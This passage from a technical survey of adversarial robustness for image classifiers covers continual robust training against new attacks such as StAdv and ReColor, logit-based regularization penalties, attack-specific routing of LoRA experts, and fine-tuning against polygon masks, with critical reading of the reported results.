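*S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on second-order statistics of the weights, and claims the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two settings, one with the L∞ radius cut to 2/255 and the other with the L2 radius raised to 1.5. RAMP alone had reached about 60% and 37% in these settings. Zhang and Wang report 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with their mixture of models from a trained curve. The 39.7% isn't directly comparable with RAMP's 29.1%, because the subset has a tenth as many classes.

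Applying RAMP unchanged to a more robust L∞-trained network would probably beat the CIFAR-10 record of 53.3% union accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 that RAMP started from dates from 2020, and Croce and Hein mention that more robust L∞ networks had appeared by 2021. In their experiments, a network that began with higher L∞ accuracy also ended with higher union accuracy, by roughly a third to a half of its initial lead.

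## Adapting to attacks outside the Lp family

E-AT and RAMP assume that the attacker stays inside a few Lp balls and that the defender knows which ones before training. But a classifier already in use may face a different kind of attack, published after it was trained. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether about ten epochs of fine-tuning per new attack can keep such a classifier robust.

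### A deadline for recovery

Suppose a company releases a classifier trained against the attacks it knows, and a research group then publishes a new attack that fools it. Anyone can use that attack until the company updates the model, so the update has to be quick. It also has to keep the model robust to the older attacks.

Three quantities define success:

- The recovery period is the time the defender has to respond after learning of a new attack.
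- The looser tolerance is the highest loss the defender accepts during that period.
- The stricter tolerance is the highest loss the defender accepts at all other times.

Both tolerances apply to the loss under the worst known attack on each image, and the new attack is included as soon as the defender learns of it. The looser tolerance applies before any fine-tuning has finished, so it mostly tests the model as released, while the stricter one tests the update.

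Retraining from scratch against every known attack might satisfy the stricter tolerance, but it needs a long recovery period. A model that generalizes to unseen attacks, such as the perceptually trained network from earlier, needs no recovery period, but its robustness to any particular attack is usually too low. The experiments report union accuracy and training hours rather than fixing values for the three quantities.

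### Moved pixels, shifted colours and kaleidoscopes

The new attacks include StAdv, which moves pixels to slightly different positions, and ReColor, which shifts the image's colours. Eight more come from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unusual distortions: Gabor patterns, snow, pixelation, JPEG changes, elastic warping, wood grain, glitches and kaleidoscope patterns. All of them use gradients to find the most damaging version of the distortion within a set strength.

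Dai and colleagues trained each WideResNet-28-10 network on CIFAR-10 against one attack and tested it against all twelve. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of these networks.

| Tested against | L2-trained | L∞-trained | StAdv-trained | Kaleidoscope-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 96.0 |
| L2 | 70.0 | 59.4 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 29.4 | 51.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
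| StAdv | 0.8 | 6.3 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| ReColor | 33.7 | 56.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Gabor | 66.9 | 68.9 | 17.6 | 39.5 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 | 57.8 | 40.9 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| JPEG | 64.2 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 45.1 | 51.0 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Wood | 70.9 | 64.2 | 77.5 | 43.1 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | 75.9 | 54.0 | 33.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 39.4 | 43.4 | 92.0 |

The L∞-trained network keeps at least 20% accuracy against every attack except StAdv. Robustness transfers much less well from non-Lp attacks to Lp attacks. The StAdv-trained network has almost no L∞ robustness, and the kaleidoscope-trained network has none in either norm. None of the four networks exceeds 1.3% union accuracy over all twelve attacks.

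### Continual robust training

The training procedure, continual robust training, has two stages:

1. Train the network for 100 epochs against the first known attack, and release it.
2. When a new attack becomes known, fine-tune the current network for ten epochs, keep the epoch that does best on the known attacks, and release the result. The next round starts from this network.

Fine-tuning uses a learning rate of 0.001, at most a tenth of the initial rate Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10. Every attack in training takes ten steps.

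Dai and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the attack in each round. The first uses only the new attack. The second is MAX with every known attack. The third extends E-AT's sampling rule from L1 and L∞ to any list of attacks, so that attack i has the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\text{err}_i}{\sum_j \text{err}_j}$$

with err defined as before. An L2-trained network fails on 97.9% of the test images under StAdv and 30.3% under L2. At those error rates, StAdv would get 97.9 / (97.9 + 30.3), or 76%, of the batches.

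MAX and the E-AT rule both replay old attacks. Replay in continual learning usually means storing old data, but here the defender only has to keep the code for each attack and rerun it on the ordinary training images.

### One sequence in full

In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network starts with L2 training, and StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks are then introduced in that order. Union accuracy covers only the attacks known at each stage. Accuracies are percentages, and the hours are for each round alone.

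| Newest attack | Rule | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | initial training | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 | 8.7 |
| StAdv | new only | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| | MAX | 83.7 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 4.0 |
| | E-AT rule | 84.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 2.4 |
| L∞ | new only | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
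| | MAX | 83.2 | 65.6 | 56.7 | 36.9 | 65.7 | 35.2 | 5.6 |
| | E-AT rule | 85.1 | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 29.0 | 2.3 |
| ReColor | new only | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| | MAX | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| | E-AT rule | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |

Training only on the newest attack fails because the network forgets StAdv. Its StAdv accuracy falls from 54.5% to 11.2% after the L∞ round and to 3.9% after the ReColor round, close to its starting value. L2 accuracy drops by 24 points in the StAdv round but returns to 70.5% in the L∞ round without any L2 training. Forgetting evidently depends on how similar the old attack is to the new one.

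With replay, the network keeps most of what it has learned, but the choice between MAX and the E-AT rule matters more than it did for Lp norms. The two methods tied on Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18, but here MAX is 6.6 points ahead, mostly because it retains more StAdv accuracy. The E-AT rule divides ten epochs among four attacks. At its final error rates, about 35% of the batches would go to L∞, 30% to StAdv and 17% to each of the others.

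Even with 25 epochs per round, the E-AT rule reaches only 31.2%, almost five points below MAX with ten. But each new attack makes every later round of MAX slower. Its last round takes 8.5 hours, while the E-AT rule takes about 2.3 hours however many attacks there are.

Training from scratch against all four attacks gives 37.4% with MAX and 30.8% when each batch gets a random attack. Fine-tuning comes within about a point and a half of training from scratch by a similar method. The last update also takes far less time than retraining, which needs 61 hours with MAX and 13 with random attacks. This comparison favours training from scratch, since the retraining times count only the epochs up to the best one, while the fine-tuning times count all ten.

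### Penalizing changes in the logits

To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. It uses the network's logits, which are the raw scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. The penalty is the distance between the logits for a clean image and those for the attacked version that moves them furthest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'}\big\|h(x') - h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

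Here ℒ_adv is the usual adversarial loss, h gives the logits, m is the number of images and x′ ranges over the altered images the chosen attack allows. If an attack moves an image's logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 2.5, 0), the distance is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. With λ at 0.5, the image adds 1.25 to the batch's penalty before averaging. The search for x′ takes one step, which limits the extra computation.

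This penalty compares the network's predictions under one attack with those on the clean image, whereas RAMP compares predictions under two attacks. The penalty therefore also works in the initial training, when the defender knows only one attack. The supporting theorem bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. With high probability, this difference is at most a constant times the sum of the average logit distances the two attacks can cause, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

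The next table shows the same sequence with the E-AT rule and the penalty. The initial training also includes the penalty, with λ = 1.

| Newest attack | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union, known | Union, all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| StAdv | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| L∞ | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
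| ReColor | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

The penalty raises the final union accuracy from 29.44% to 34.92%. L2 and L∞ accuracy hardly change, but StAdv accuracy rises by 13.7 points and ReColor accuracy by 4.3, so nearly every image that withstands the L∞ attack now also withstands the other three. MAX without the penalty still does slightly better, at 36.0%, but its last round takes two and a half times as long.

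Much of the penalty's benefit is present before any fine-tuning. The penalized L2-trained network already has 31.3% union accuracy over all four attacks, more than the unpenalized network reaches after three rounds of fine-tuning. This matters for the looser tolerance because when StAdv first appears, the penalized network has 48.2% accuracy against it, compared with 2.1% for the unpenalized network.

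The first update makes the penalized network more vulnerable to L∞ attacks, which the defender doesn't know about yet. L∞ accuracy falls from 34.0% to 15.4%, and union accuracy over all four attacks falls by half. The update still counts as a success under the formal definition, which includes only known attacks, but an attacker who already had the L∞ attack would succeed more often after it.

The last round raises the network's ReColor accuracy only from 72.2% to 72.4%. A defender should therefore test the current model against a new attack before deciding whether to fine-tune.

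The penalty also helps when the defender trains only on the newest attack. With the penalty, L2 accuracy falls by 7.6 points in the StAdv round, compared with 24.3 without it. But union accuracy after the ReColor round is only 19.2% even with the penalty, so it isn't a substitute for replaying earlier attacks.

Applying the penalty to the features just before the last layer, instead of the logits, gives the best final union accuracy of any ten-epoch run in this sequence (37.2%, with λ = 5). However, clean accuracy is 83.9%, compared with 87.6% for the logit version.

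The penalty adds about 40% to the fine-tuning time, but how much it adds to the initial training time is a little uncertain. The main results list 17.2 hours for the initial training, twice the time without the penalty, while the appendix lists 11.2 hours for the same model. The lower figure is much more consistent with the 40% increase in fine-tuning time.

### Is the StAdv robustness real?

The gain in union accuracy comes mainly from StAdv, so it depends on how well the StAdv attack works in testing. The L2 and L∞ accuracies in these tables come from the full AutoAttack, but StAdv and ReColor accuracy each come from a single attack with 20 steps. Training a network to keep its logits stable may also leave little useful gradient for an attack, which could then fail to find successful perturbations that exist.

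Some of the appendix results look like this. For networks initially trained against elastic warping, StAdv accuracy changes erratically with the strength of the penalty:

| λ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 51.4% | 41.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 40.1% | 28.4% |

Real robustness would be unlikely to jump by 44 points, fall by 34 and then rise by 22 while L2 accuracy barely moves. Large differences between training runs could also cause these swings. The L2-trained network's gain of 5.6 points in L∞ robustness, measured with AutoAttack, suggests that at least some of the penalty's benefit is real. A stronger StAdv attack, with more steps and several random restarts, would help settle the question.

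### The order of attacks and the dataset

Dai and colleagues also ran a sequence of L∞, StAdv, ReColor and then L2, and repeated both sequences on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the final union accuracy over all four attacks, in per cent. Each fine-tuning entry gives two results, the first with ten epochs per round and the second with 25.

| Dataset | First attack | E-AT rule | E-AT rule with penalty | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
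|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 29.4 / 31.2 | 34.9 / 36.8 | 36.0 / 36.9 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 37.2 / 36.8 | 38.2 / 40.0 | 41.5 / 41.2 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 10.6 / 8.4 | 8.1 / 7.4 | 14.6 / 14.8 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 15.8 / 16.1 | 16.0 / 13.9 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 19.2 |
| ImageNette | L2 | 36.3 / 40.7 | 42.6 / 44.6 | 41.4 / 44.8 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette | L∞ | 50.6 / 51.0 | 52.0 / 52.2 | 54.2 / 53.9 | 55.3 |

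Starting with L∞ is better on every dataset and with every fine-tuning method. On CIFAR-10, it improves the plain E-AT rule by 7.8 points, more than the penalty does in either sequence. Croce and Hein's results suggested starting from the norm to which the final model will be least robust, which is again L∞ for the CIFAR-10 networks fine-tuned with replay. The later attacks also come in a different order in the two sequences, so the first attack may not explain the entire gap, but L∞ is probably the best choice for a defender who can use only one attack in the initial training.

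The penalty is less reliable than the first CIFAR-10 sequence suggests. With ten epochs per round, its effect ranges from a gain of 6.3 points on ImageNette to a loss of 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 results to the difficulty of the dataset, on which even L∞ accuracy reaches only about 25%. MAX with ten epochs has the best fine-tuning result in five of the six rows. None of these sequences combines MAX with the penalty, although that seems an obvious next test.

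On ImageNette, three rounds of fine-tuning can barely improve union accuracy. The L∞-trained network has 50.3% union accuracy over the four attacks before fine-tuning and 50.6% after fine-tuning on all four with the E-AT rule. StAdv accuracy rises from 61.3% to 69.5%, but a fall in L∞ accuracy from 56.9% to 52.2% offsets this gain. MAX is the better choice here because L∞ accuracy already limits union accuracy, but it raises union accuracy by only four points.

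### The penalty in fine-tuning alone

To isolate the penalty's effect during fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues took ImageNette networks trained without it and fine-tuned each on one new attack, using the E-AT rule with and without the penalty. They tested all 144 pairings of initial and new attack from a set of twelve. The penalty improved union accuracy in most pairings, and clean accuracy generally fell. The paper's introduction gives the largest gain in union accuracy as 7.85 points, for an L2-trained network fine-tuned on snow. However, the detailed results include a gain of 8.66 points, for a StAdv-trained network fine-tuned on kaleidoscope patterns.

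A version that needs less compute replaces the attack inside the penalty with random noise. In initial training, using uniform noise raises the union accuracy of an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network over all twelve attacks from 1.3% to 8.4%, compared with 5.5% for the attack-based penalty, but lowers its L∞ accuracy from 51.0% to 40.6%. In fine-tuning, the noise version lowered union accuracy for many pairings, so it is suitable only for initial training.

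### Routing between attack-specific modules

Continual robust training changes the same weights for every attack, which is why old robustness can disappear. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, instead leave a large pretrained vision transformer frozen and add small trainable parts. The added parts include a shared pool of experts, which are LoRA modules, and one router per attack. The network processes an image as follows:

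1. A separate sentinel network compares the image's features with a learned description of each attack and selects the router for the closest match.
2. The router scores the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights.
3. The network adds up the chosen experts' outputs using those weights, and classifies the image.

When a new attack arrives, the trainer adds a router and updates the experts for 30 epochs, then trains the sentinel for 20. To prevent forgetting, the trainer averages the old and new weights of the most active experts equally. To train the sentinel without storing old images, the trainer keeps only the mean and covariance of each earlier attack's features and draws artificial examples from them. The method trains about 58,000 parameters, compared with more than 80 million for the competing methods.

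On ImageNet, after a sequence of five attacks, the system reaches 68.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 70.3% on clean images. The best competing method, which stores and replays old images, reaches 59.4% and 61.0%. Most of the five attacks search for similar small perturbations in different ways, so adapting to them is much easier than adapting from L2 to StAdv.

The router is a more serious problem because an attacker who knows the design can look for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and makes the sentinel choose the wrong router. The main paper doesn't describe any attack of this kind or state which network the attacks targeted when they produced the test images.

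The results suggest that the attacks didn't target the complete system. AutoAttack lowers accuracy by less than two points at a radius of 8/255, whereas Croce and Hein's XCiT-S, which was trained specifically against L∞, falls from 72.8% to 41.7% at 4/255. Accuracy is also slightly higher under AutoAttack (68.5%) than under plain PGD (67.4%), and about the same as under FGSM, a single-step attack (68.6%). An ensemble of strong attacks should lower accuracy far more than one gradient step if both can follow the gradients of the whole system.

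A second experiment, with L∞, L2 and L1 attacks in sequence, reports 38.2% union accuracy. For all seven methods compared, the union accuracy equals the L1 accuracy to two decimal places, so the reported union figure may be the lowest of the three accuracies and not a true union accuracy.

Adding the sentinel to the experts also accounts for much of the improvement, raising accuracy under PGD from 55.9% to 64.6% and clean accuracy from 54.5% to 66.5%. The system thus depends heavily on recognizing the type of attack, which an attacker has a strong incentive to disguise. Wang and colleagues' design has no safeguard like Zhang and Wang's, which uses only versions with nearly equal worst-case accuracy. The design may still prove useful, but its robustness is unknown until someone attacks the sentinel, router and experts together.

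### An ordinary start against geometric masks

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned only networks that had already had 100 epochs of adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, started from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They made three versions by fine-tuning it for three epochs with semi-transparent polygon patterns overlaid on half of the training images.

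The networks learned to ignore the patterns and still had 75% to 77% accuracy on clean images. The protection carried over to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Masks made of 5-sided or 20-sided polygons changed fewer than 16% of the networks' correct answers, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network.

This result is much better than the one Croce and Hein got when they started from an ordinarily trained classifier, where three epochs of E-AT lowered clean accuracy by 27.8 points, probably because the masks are far easier to learn. They are fixed patterns that aren't optimized against the network, so fine-tuning on them is more like ordinary data augmentation than adversarial training. An attacker who could choose the colours and positions of the polygons for each image would be harder to defend against, and Zimmerli and colleagues didn't test one that uses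 gradients.
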